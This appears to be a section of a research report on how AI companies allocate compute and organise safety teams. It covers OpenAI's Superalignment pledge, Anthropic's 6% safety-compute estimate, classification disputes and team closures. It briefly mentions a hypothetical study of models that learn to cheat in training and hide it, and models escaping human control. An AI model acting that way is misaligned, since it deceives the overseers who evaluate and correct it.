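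Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal's *Going Underground* (2014) is the most detailed study of how bootlegging affects the person who does it. They studied a large technology company, given the pseudonym Neptune, that allowed its researchers no time for their own projects and audited how they spent their hours. They interviewed 35 researchers and managers and sent an anonymous survey to all 600 senior scientists and engineers on the technical career ladder. Of these, 408 replied, and 238 gave answers complete enough to use.

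These people said that three years earlier they had spent an average of 14% of their time on unofficial projects, or about 35 days in a year of 250 working days.

One engineer said that when he and a colleague proposed a product, their managers told them not to be stupid because people had tried it years ago. The two made some by hand and gave it to people who lived nearby. When the managers still objected, the engineers showed them that nine of ten consumers had liked it. He said that getting some data "changes the whole power balance". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the engineers gained real authority by learning something their managers didn't know. They also put off the managers' decision until they had evidence, which the study describes as one of the main advantages of bootlegging.

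Criscuolo and her co-authors compared the time people spent on unofficial projects with their annual ratings at Neptune. A committee of managers rates each person's contribution to new products and processes, largely by its effect on sales and costs. The top rating, which 24% of the sample held, helps determine salary and promotion. People who had spent 23% of their time on unofficial projects were 17% more likely to receive it than people who had spent 14%. That figure is for someone with a previous top rating who works at headquarters in one of the more successful units, so it may not apply to a newcomer in a less successful unit.

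The benefit depended heavily on where people worked. Time spent bootlegging made no difference to a person's chances of getting the top rating in units with few top-rated researchers or in units where few colleagues bootlegged. Partway through the period, Neptune introduced stricter checks on early-stage ideas. Average bootlegging then fell, and people who increased theirs were less likely to get the top rating.

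These results have several weaknesses. People had to remember how they had spent their time three years before, and those who had since done well may have remembered their side projects more generously. Everyone at Neptune faced the new checks, so the study had no comparison group for that change. The main calculations also allowed for unmeasured similarities among people in the same grade. That is reasonable, but there were only three grades, and with so few groups this method usually makes results look more certain than they are.

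The study also found that researchers whose work would take more than two years to reach the market had about half the odds of a top rating, after allowing for their past ratings and other differences. This matters for long-range safety work. Bootlegging helped people at Neptune partly because it produced things that a committee could soon count.

### Official free time

Some companies officially allow a limited amount of unapproved work. 3M let staff spend 15% of their time on their own projects, and Google allowed 20%. According to *Going Underground*, Google has claimed that half of its innovations began this way. That figure does not show how many employees used the time or how many projects failed.

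The limited evidence on actual use is less favorable. Criscuolo and ter Wal (2017), in *Don't cramp my style!*, wrote that Google had largely dropped the scheme, reportedly because employees couldn't find the time. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this, because employees whose promotion depends on their main project have a reason to keep working on it even when they are officially allowed to spend Fridays on something else.

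Even the Post-it note, 3M's best-known example, is doubtful evidence for its 15% rule. Criscuolo and ter Wal present it as bootlegging, though people often credit it to free time. In 1968, an employee found a glue that stuck too weakly, and the company abandoned the project. He kept working on the glue for six years, until a colleague helped him see that it would suit sticky notes. He may have used his 15% time for some of this work, but the rule doesn't explain why he continued after the company had dropped the project.

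Neptune gave its researchers no free time for side projects, but they spent almost as much of their week on them as 3M officially allowed. A free-time rule may therefore mostly permit what researchers already do. That could still matter to cautious people, since working on side projects without permission favours those willing to break a rule.

Companies can also offer small sums that researchers bid for. Following Criscuolo and ter Wal's research, one multinational introduced such a fund, which Imperial College London's *Multinationals are rich in R&D talent* describes as giving its researchers much-needed autonomy. But researchers who bid have to explain an idea before there is much evidence for it, rather than waiting until there is more. Criscuolo and ter Wal warn that early criticism can kill a good idea.

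### From side project to company strategy

Even a successful side project needs support from others before it changes what a company does. Robert Burgelman's 1983 study followed six internal ventures at a large diversified company and described the people each one needed. First, someone close to the research connected a technical possibility with a need. A champion then found enough money and help to show that the idea could work, sometimes by bootlegging. A middle manager turned the result into a growing business and persuaded senior executives that it belonged in the company's future. The executives usually changed the official strategy last, to include a business that already existed.

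Burgelman later described a case at the chip maker Intel, whose leaders didn't want to develop a type of processor, called RISC, that might compete with their main product. In the 1980s, an engineer named Les Kohn got a RISC chip, the i860, through the company's planning process by presenting it as an accessory to the main processor. By the time senior managers understood that it could stand alone, it had supporters inside the company and interested customers. Intel then adopted RISC as part of its strategy, though it later refocused on its original processor line.

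In both studies, the middle manager matters as much as the inventor. If Leila's pilot works, someone has to persuade the training team to change how it trains models, and she probably can't do that herself. The studies can't show how often such efforts succeed, because Burgelman followed only ideas that had become ventures and missed those dropped earlier.

### When the experiment needs metered chips

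The engineers at Neptune needed materials, a few spare afternoons and ten willing consumers. Leila can do part of her work in the same way. She can read, think, analyse records of earlier training runs and try her idea on small models using chips her team already has. She can spend a Friday afternoon on this without anyone's approval, and nobody else would notice anything unusual.

A large training run is different because it occupies chips that another team may be waiting for, and a shared computing system normally records who started it. AI agents could replace some of the colleagues a bootlegger would otherwise have to recruit, but they also run on metered chips. If the company lets low-priority jobs use idle chips, Leila could do more without asking, though this would suit many small experiments better than one long run that another team could interrupt.

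The bigger difficulty is that a small experiment may not persuade anyone. Nine satisfied consumers were good evidence that others would like Neptune's product. But if the kind of cheating Leila is looking for appears only in large models, her manager would learn almost nothing from her failure to find it in a small one. She would need approval for the expensive experiment before she had the evidence to justify it. Bootlegging may therefore still help, but mainly with questions that small models can answer.

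Free time has the same limit, because a fifth of the week without any chips would let Leila develop ideas but not test them at full size. The Howard Hughes scientists received money and freedom together, so their results give little reason to expect the same from freedom alone. The closest equivalent for Leila would be a five-year chip allowance of her own that she could move from a failed experiment to a new one.

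*Managing Autonomy in Industrial Research and Development* found that researchers had more autonomy on projects with very few or very many resources than on those in between. If AI companies follow this pattern, Leila would have the least autonomy on a study like hers, which is too big to escape notice and too small to be one of the company's main projects. But the people who run the largest projects may have earned their autonomy before they got those projects, so a bigger budget wouldn't necessarily give her more.

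Bailyn's finding about methods probably survives the move to AI best, because metered chips add another sign-off to the ones she described.

Intel is a closer comparison for how AI companies divide their chips. In the early 1980s, it made memory chips and microprocessors in the same factories and divided the space according to how much profit each wafer of silicon would bring. Microprocessors earned more, so they gradually took up more of the space. Burgelman found that by the time senior executives decided in 1985 to leave the main part of the memory business, managers applying this rule had already moved most of the capacity away from memory. An AI company that divided its chips by revenue could shrink its safety research in the same way, without anyone rejecting a safety proposal. Setting aside a fixed share for safety would prevent this, as long as the share was large enough for the experiments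 that matter.

The rewards for bootlegging may not carry over to safety research, even for cheap projects. Neptune's committee rewarded work that raised sales or cut costs, so a bootlegger did well if the managers eventually agreed that the idea was valuable. *The Nature of Underground Innovation*, a study of a multinational car company, found that some employees had what it calls a missionary aim, which was to change how the company worked. Much unapproved safety research would have this aim. If Leila's data showed that the company should delay a launch, her managers might accept the data and still wish that she had spent the time on something else.

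AI companies also have a good reason to tolerate less bootlegging. When the engineers at Neptune made a product by hand, the worst likely result was that ten people wouldn't like it. Leila might have to train a capable model to cheat, and an error in how she contained it could affect people who had no part in her study. Keeping an idea from managers until it is ready protects it from early criticism, but here the critics might be the only people who would notice the error.

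## Company records on who gets compute

A shared computing system normally records who starts each job, so an AI company can see in detail who uses its chips. Outsiders see very little of these records. The public evidence is mainly interviews with OpenAI's chief research officer, a journalist's account of one OpenAI safety team, and an estimate that Anthropic published for one week in July 2026.

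### How OpenAI divides its chips

OpenAI's leaders say that executives first split the company's compute between research and products. The heads of research then divide the research share among projects, and a small team moves chips between projects as needs change. If a new product became popular, the heads of research might have less to divide, and a study like Leila's could lose its chips even though nobody thought less of it.

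Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described his part in allocating compute in a December 2025 podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*. Every one to two months, he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. The research organisation has about 500 people, and Chen wants them to learn its priorities from how he allocates compute as well as from what he tells them. He said the hardest decisions are those where OpenAI can't fund a project for now.

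Two people can't know 300 projects well. Even ten minutes on each would take 50 hours, and they would have to start again a month or two later. Chen and Pachocki have formal authority over the whole list, but they probably have real authority only over the projects that use the most chips or that they already know well. For the rest, they presumably rely on what managers tell them. A small project should therefore be easier to get approved than a large one. Leila's full study would be big enough to attract Chen and Pachocki's attention, and her manager would have to argue for it against other managers who were just as sure of their own projects.

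The ranking doesn't fully determine who gets chips, since Chen also said that people are very creative in trying to make "backroom deals" for them. A researcher with friends on a well-supplied team may get more compute than her place on the list suggests, an advantage newcomers lack.

Chen said that OpenAI uses more compute for exploratory research than for training the models themselves. He was talking about the search for the next major way to improve AI, and he didn't say how much of the exploration concerned safety or how much of it individual researchers had chosen.

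By the following summer, the process had become more directive. In a Latent Space interview, *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said that each large research group now ties three to five main bets to the company's research plan, and that these bets get big blocks of compute. Managers also get flexible pools of compute, which they can use for work they believe in or to adjust the amounts he and Pachocki have set.

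The flexible pools give discretion to managers, and a researcher benefits only if her manager passes some of it on. Suppose Leila's manager has 100 chips for fifteen people. He can give her five for a pilot without asking anyone. But if the full study needs 80, the other fourteen people would have to share 20, so he will probably tell her to get it adopted as one of the group's main bets.

Chen said OpenAI organises its research into three areas: pre-training, which gives models broad knowledge; reinforcement learning, which teaches them to reason with it; and alignment together with post-training, the later training that shapes how a finished model behaves. If alignment and post-training share one list of three to five bets, long-range safety research has to compete for a place on it with work that makes the next product more useful. Chen didn't say how many of the bets were about safety.

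Chen's main example of a successful bet was reasoning, which led to OpenAI's o1 model. People in the company had asked why they should try something new when the existing methods worked so well. Chen credited Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever and others with having enough conviction to push the work forward, and said that it still took a lot of steering to get the company behind it. He added that many parts of the research plan had started with a researcher who had no senior backing but brought "cold hard evidence". Leila would need senior backing first, because producing her evidence would take a lot of compute.

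Chen was describing his own procedure in public while rivals were trying to hire his staff, so he had good reason to make OpenAI sound like a place where good ideas win. His interviews are fairly strong evidence of where formal authority lies and how the process is meant to work, but they can't show how it looks to a researcher whose project ranked low.

### The Superalignment team's chips

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead a safety team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It closed the team in May 2024.

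Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, gives the fullest account of what happened to the promised chips. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Between these reviews, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects. The same people said that senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

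The team published some work, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. The same difference between small and large studies arose in Leila's case. The team could start work, and nobody seems to have forbidden any particular question, but it couldn't carry out the experiments it thought most important.

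Leike made the same complaint publicly when he resigned. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had come second to "shiny products".

Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike and said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff forced his return. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never came back to work. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about its chips. One person disputed this and said the team had faced shortages from the beginning.

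Both could be partly right, since a shortage can exist from the start and then get worse. If the trouble began in November, the team lost compute because it lost its protector, but if it began in July, even a co-founder who sat on the board couldn't obtain what the company had announced. In either case, the public promise gave the team no control over any chips, and it had to ask for them each quarter like everyone else.

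A quarterly budget is also an odd way to fund a four-year research programme. Scientists with Howard Hughes appointments could fail early and still expect several more years of support. A researcher on Leike's team deciding in her second month whether to begin a year-long experiment would have had to guess the size of the next three budgets.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and most or all of them probably sympathised with the team. They told him they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, although Altman said that the company had never done so and was changing the terms. People with these fears are less likely to speak up lightly, but because they stayed anonymous, nobody can check what most of them knew at first hand. Still, their accounts agree with one another and with what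 Leike said under his own name, so it is hard to doubt that the team was short of chips.

The evidence on how Superalignment's treatment compared with other teams' is much weaker. Kahn doesn't report how much compute Superalignment received or how often OpenAI refused flex requests from other teams. If OpenAI refused capability teams just as often, the refusals mostly show that chips were scarce, although OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of them to Superalignment.

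OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike on social media, thanking him and saying that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. The approach they described put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about making future ones safe. That may have been where the work would do the most good, but it would have meant a different job for a researcher who had joined to work on the longer-term problem, even if the chips had arrived.

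### Three readings of 20%

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the rest in the last.

"Secured to date" also fixed the amount at what OpenAI had in July 2023, while the company kept buying more. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year of the pledge and its fleet of chips doubled every year. The table shows the team's share of the whole fleet under each reading.

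| Year | Whole fleet | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The fleet would provide 1,500 units over the four years. The team would get 80 of them under the most generous reading in the table and 20 under each of the other two. Someone who took the announcement to mean a fifth of OpenAI's compute every year would have expected 300, 15 times the lower figure.

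The fleet may have more than doubled each year. OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year, according to Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Spending isn't the same as computing power, but if the fleet had tripled each year, 20 units would have been only 0.7% of it by the fourth year.

The decline would matter most for experiments on the newest models, because those models grow along with the fleet. If testing an idea on the latest model takes 2% of a year's compute, each test uses 2 units in the first year and 16 in the fourth. A team with 20 units a year could run ten tests in the first year but only one in the fourth, and a team with 5 units could run two in the first year and none in the fourth. A safety researcher could lose most of her operational autonomy this way even if she kept the compute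 budget she was promised.

The ambiguity also makes it hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. If the promise meant 20 units in the first year, Kahn's sources leave little doubt that OpenAI broke it. If it meant 5, their statement that the team got far less than 20% doesn't settle the question. And if OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, nobody could have shown a breach before July 2026, by which time the team had been gone for two years. A promise of a fixed share of each quarter's research compute, which the team's own leaders could use as they liked, would have been much easier to check.

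### Anthropic's estimate for one week

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company hoped others would adopt the same measures. Anthropic was trying to show how a slowdown might work, so whether its own researchers had enough chips was a side issue.

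Safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research and development took about 12%. The two figures may overlap, because AI agents can also work on safety.

The 6% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%. Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute in one week of 2026, and leaves out the chips that serve customers. OpenAI's was a share of all the compute it had secured by a certain date. Gan also mentions a call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Those budgets include salaries, so a company could meet that target with a much smaller share of its chips.

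One week is also a short period for work that comes in bursts. Suppose Anthropic's researchers used 100 units of compute that week, of which 6 went to safety and 50 to a single large training run. If the run had finished the week before and nobody had yet taken over its chips, the safety share would have been 12% instead of 6%, even though safety work used the same amount of compute. A quarterly average would be more informative, as would the range from week to week.

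Anthropic argued that the share of compute used for safety doesn't measure its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports this argument alongside the figures. The argument is reasonable, since someone writing about how an AI system should weigh conflicting instructions may need almost no compute. A company could have a fifth of its researchers working on safety and still use only 6% of its research compute for that work.

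But researchers may use few chips either because their work needs few or because they didn't expect to get more and chose their work accordingly. If Leila gives up on her full study and spends the year on small models, her compute use will look suited to her project. Kahn's sources described a team that published a paper with the chips it had and dropped its bigger ideas. From its chip count alone, that team would have seemed to have modest needs.

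The argument may also be getting weaker as AI does more of the research. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI agents need compute, so a researcher who once needed only time and a few colleagues may now fall behind if she can't run many agents. Even the more philosophical safety work could come to depend on compute.

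Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations check figures like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would be an improvement, particularly since an earlier outside assessment that Pistillo and colleagues described dropped its check of safety compute partway through.

### What 6% is worth

A small share of Anthropic's research compute is still a great deal of money. By Josh You's figures, Anthropic's bill for chips and other infrastructure came to nearly $10 billion between July and September 2026, a period that includes the week of the estimate. Gan discusses one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went on something other than paying customers. Gan also quotes Anthropic's own financial filing, and the calculation below assumes that the 73% is Anthropic's. It further assumes that all of that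 spending was for AI research and development, that a dollar bought the same amount of compute for every purpose, and that the July week was typical of the quarter. Safety compute would then have cost

$10 billion × 0.73 × 0.06 ≈ $440 million for the quarter,

or about $34 million a week and $1.75 billion a year.

The estimate could be too low because the 73% is a minimum, or too high because that figure includes the staff's own use of Claude for everyday work. If research and development accounted for only half of all compute spending, safety would have cost about $1.2 billion a year, and if it accounted for 80%, about $1.9 billion. The amount was probably more than $1 billion a year, provided that the July week wasn't unusual.

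According to You, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure for the whole company in 2023. Its safety researchers may now use about that much every three months. They aren't necessarily better placed than before, because the models they study have also grown, and many of their experiments need more compute as the models grow.

The size of the share depends on which total it is measured against. Six percent of 73% is a little over 4% of Anthropic's total compute spending, which is close to the 5% that Gan's economic model assigns to safety when a company develops AI at full speed. However, Gan took the 5% from a hypothetical scenario.

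Each of those chips could probably have been used for something else. In its filing, as Gan quotes it, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use, and adds that demand has historically exceeded supply. Anthropic also warns that it might end up with equipment that doesn't suit its needs. The company would give up much less by assigning Leila chips that are poor for serving customers but adequate for experiments.

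### Which jobs count as safety

Compute is easier to verify than most things about research, as Anthropic says, because chips are physical objects and a computer can log every hour they run. The log doesn't record what the work was for, so someone has to decide which hours count as safety work, and that decision can change safety's share of compute a good deal.

Anthropic had to make a similar judgement when it measured how much research AI does. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated each one was. Grading automation is difficult, even with evidence of how a task was done. Judging whether a training run was for safety is harder, because it depends on what the researchers wanted and what they expected to happen to the results.

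In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter test, under which any job that helps capability would count as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Companies would log every job with its owner, chips, code and data, and a mixture of AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that many cases are borderline.

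Suppose a company's researchers use 100 units of compute, of which 4 help only with safety, 6 help with both safety and capability, and 90 help only with capability. If the company counts everything its staff consider safety work, it can report 10%. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, it would report 4%. Both figures are truthful, and each researcher has the same amount of compute in either case.

Leila's study would probably be among the 6 units, because a model that cheats less is also more useful to customers. Under the stricter rule, her training runs would count as capability research. If the company had agreed to limit such research, she would have to compete with the training teams for the remaining compute. How her runs were classified could affect whose approval she needed and how likely she was to get it.

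Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let a company speed up AI under another name, and they don't much mind how small jobs are classified. That seems sensible for their aim, which is to slow AI progress. But their approach would be a poor way to find out whether safety researchers can do the work they believe in, because it would count some of those researchers' most useful projects as capability research.

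The overlap also affects whether a company should set aside a fixed share of chips for safety, which would protect researchers from the quarterly bargaining that Leike's team went through. In Gan's simulations, a company loses little by committing to a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, as long as the safety work doesn't also advance capability. When it does, the commitment becomes riskier, because the extra safety compute may bring dangerous capabilities closer.

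As a partial remedy for doubtful labels, Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects they classed as something other than capability research, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. Readers could then judge whether a "safety" project deserved the name. If the descriptions also included who proposed each project, they would be some of the best evidence available about researchers' discretion.

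### Requests and refusals

A safety team's share of compute doesn't show how much discretion its researchers have. Two teams might each use 6 units, one because it asked for 6 and the other because it asked for 30 and its managers refused most of the requests. The first team has all the freedom it wants, and the second has very little. Even in the first team, the lead may have planned every experiment, leaving a researcher no way to start on her own idea.

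Dean and Larsen's proposed log would include the owner of each job, which would show whether chips went to many people or a few. But the owner may only be the person who submitted the job, and the log would omit refused requests because they never become jobs. To fill these gaps, a company would need to record who asked for chips, how many they wanted, how long they waited, who decided and what they got. A company with a formal process like OpenAI's flex requests may already have most of this in its emails and spreadsheets. Publishing the totals for safety and capability teams side by side would show whether one group was refused more often, a comparison missing from Kahn's account.

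The companies are a long way from publishing that. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) was still proposing, as a first step, that they regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX don't appear to have published a figure comparable to Anthropic's for the share of compute that goes to safety, although one may exist in a little-noticed document.

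AI companies have generally been disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its annual survey of AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the training code, dataset size or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders can estimate some of the missing information. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how its researchers estimate the compute that five large developers use for research and for running models, including capacity they rent from other companies. Outsiders would find it much harder to estimate the share used for safety, because safety researchers can run their experiments on the same chips as everyone else.

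## Records of safety teams created, moved and closed

Outsiders can track safety teams more easily than they can track chips. Companies announce new teams and advertise jobs on them, and journalists often find out when a team closes. A researcher's team matters because its charter determines which problems she can work on without having to argue for them.

### What a charter gives and forbids

Leila's team has a charter to catch misbehaviour in finished models, so she can spend three months on a better detector without persuading anyone that detection matters. When the company plans next year's hiring, her manager can ask for another engineer to do work the company has already said it wants. If a product group tries to borrow two of his staff before a launch, he can say what work won't get done. Without a charter, Leila could do the same research, but she would have to defend it each time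 someone wanted her to work on something else.

The same charter rules out most of her study of cheating, because the word "finished" leaves training to another team. It also requires her team to check the company's detectors before a launch when the company needs that done, even if she thinks the cheating question is more urgent. A vaguer charter, such as "study misbehaviour in AI models", would cover her study, but it would also cover every complaint about a rude chatbot, and her manager would have fewer grounds for turning those away.

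A safety team can be assigned to study a risk without having any power to act on it. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness, its team for severe risks. The duties included working out how a model might cause harm, running the tests and setting the thresholds for concern (SiliconANGLE, 2025). These duties carry a lot of influence over the research, but under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff only recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

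### How companies word the purpose

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team said in 2024 that it worked on "technical approaches to existential risk from AI systems", meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Anthropic has said that its alignment team looks for ways to "train, evaluate, and monitor highly-capable models safely", and that its Societal Impacts team explores "how AI is used in the real world". OpenAI's Alignment team wants AI to "robustly follow human intent across a wide range of scenarios", according to a job posting quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. OpenAI's Preparedness team has a narrower subject, and its work is based on a framework that covers "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm", according to the company's description quoted in *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*.

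Leila could take her study to any of these teams, but she would have to pitch it differently to each one. Anthropic's alignment team would probably accept it as it stands. At Google DeepMind, she might argue that a model that hides its cheating could one day escape human control. Preparedness would want to know what severe harm the cheating could cause, and Societal Impacts would ask whether any customers had experienced it. If she wanted to study whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier, Societal Impacts would be the only obvious choice.

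These descriptions are partly advertisements. Bailyn found that recruiters promised scientists more exploratory work than the job involved. A sentence on a careers page also can't show how a team lead interprets the charter when someone proposes an awkward project.

### Six teams

OpenAI's safety teams have the best-documented history. In 2023, after the head of its trust and safety division stepped down, the company replaced the division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would deal with the safe release of models, Superalignment with AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness with safety assessments of OpenAI's models. The reorganisation gave long-range work a formal place in the company. The table covers later changes at OpenAI and two earlier closures elsewhere.

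| Team | Founded | Stated purpose | Closed or moved | Where the staff went | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Ethics and Society | Before 2020 | Build the company's AI principles into its products | Cut in October 2022, closed in March 2023 | Most joined other teams in 2022; Microsoft laid off the rest | Moving the work into product teams |
| Meta Responsible AI | 2019 | Find problems in how Meta trained its models | November 2023 | Mostly generative AI products, some to AI infrastructure | Bringing staff closer to products |
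| OpenAI Superalignment | July 2023 | Control AI much more intelligent than people | May 2024 | Both leaders left the company; others joined other research teams | Integrating the work across research |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Unclear | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI | October 2024 | Economists to the chief economist, the rest to several teams | None beyond its leader's departure |
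| OpenAI Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Promote the company's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Early 2026 | Seven staff to other teams; its leader became "chief futurist" | Routine reorganisation |
| OpenAI Preparedness | October 2023 | Assess and prepare for severe risks | Reported split in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes | Subject leads in existing teams | "Streamlining", though it denies closing the team |

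The Microsoft and Meta teams employed responsible AI practitioners, whose work was already close to products. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, who reported the Microsoft closure, found that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a cut in 2022. Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its rules for responsible AI but closed the team that had helped designers apply them. Before Meta closed its team, Business Insider reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other groups before it could put its ideas into practice, so its members may not have had much discretion to lose.

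The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had closed Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts the company had divided the work by subject, so they differ mainly over whether the result is still a team. The division might make little difference to someone who tests models for biological risks. It would matter more to Leila, because cheating doesn't clearly belong to any of the three subjects, and she would need one of the leaders to interpret their subject broadly enough to include it.

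A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). A single executive over both can quickly settle a dispute between a safety team and a training team. But if that executive sides with the training team, the safety team no longer has a separate head to take its case higher.

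A closed team's name is a poor guide to what work ended. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes Mission Alignment as a seven-person team that promoted the company's mission, though its name suggests a technical group. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* calls the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the former head of OpenAI's Alignment team, which is a separate research group. OpenAI's alignment research continued, but someone counting closures from headlines could easily record it as ended.

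The table also can't show that companies close safety teams more readily than other teams. OpenAI also shut down its video app, Sora, and twelve executives had left the company in 2026 by August, according to a count The Next Web cites. Reporters cover the closure of a safety team but have no reason to write about one that continues. A researcher's agenda can also change while her team stays open. Nanda's group at Google DeepMind remained in place when it replaced its old goal with a new one.

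OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months of a planned four years, Mission Alignment about a year and a half, and Preparedness less than three years before its reported split. In Azoulay and colleagues' study, scientists with long and flexible funding pulled ahead of the others only after four or five years. A researcher at OpenAI could still work on one problem for that long, but she would probably have to fit it to the charters of two or three successive teams.

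### The case for and against a central team

Critics of these closures say that a separate team protects work that doesn't contribute to a product. Inside a product group, a safety researcher's manager has to launch a product and will compare her with colleagues who are helping to launch it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that she will gradually shift her effort towards the launch too.

Companies reply that a central team can be easy to ignore. Its members write warnings about models that other people build, and those people may read the warnings late or not at all. The Next Web makes this case for the Preparedness change, noting that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams and considered it an improvement. Such a move would also help with one of Leila's problems, because a study of training would fall within her team's charter if she sat in the training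 team, although her new manager would have his own schedule to meet.

The size of a project probably matters more than either side allows. Suppose a study needs one person from each of four product groups, and each manager would spare someone with a probability of 0.7, whatever the others decide. All four agree with a probability of

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24.

If the same four people belonged to one safety team, a single manager could approve the study, and the probability would be 0.7. Now suppose that the study is small enough for any one of the four groups to do alone. The probability that at least one manager accepts it is

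1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.99.

Dispersal therefore helps small studies, which get four chances instead of one, but hurts large ones. In practice, the managers would face many of the same launch dates, so they would tend to give the same answer, and both figures would move towards 0.7. Leila would also have to know the other three managers well enough to ask.

The companies' argument is mostly about influence, but a researcher can gain influence while losing her choice of problem. Someone who moves from a safety team to a product group may see her work reach millions of users within a month but never again choose her own research question. In Bailyn's terms, she has lost strategic autonomy while keeping operational autonomy.

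### Whether the work carried on

Preparedness offers the best evidence that work can survive a reorganisation. In early August 2026, soon after the reported split, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's ability to attack computer systems had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Someone was therefore still measuring that ability, and the result led to action by someone with authority, though The Next Web points out that OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a programme that contains models during research, tests their alignment when staff use them internally, and guards against misuse after release. Preparedness or Safety Systems might have done much of this work before.

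The team's leadership was less stable. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning within a year. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 and ran the team for about five months, then took a narrower job studying AI that improves itself. A manager can defend a team's charter better after being there long enough to know what the team gave up last time. OpenAI (2026) had said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the people who apply a framework can change even while it remains in force.

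OpenAI still has an Alignment team and publishes alignment research, but it is doubtful that the Superalignment team's programme survived. The job posting for the current team describes making AI follow human intent in difficult situations, and the four-year deadline for solving alignment for much more intelligent systems is gone. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over alignment work in May 2024 and left for Anthropic that August. Jan Leike, one of Superalignment's two leaders, had already moved there and said he would continue several of the same lines of research, including using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. A member of the old team who wanted to finish a particular experiment might have found that easier at another company.

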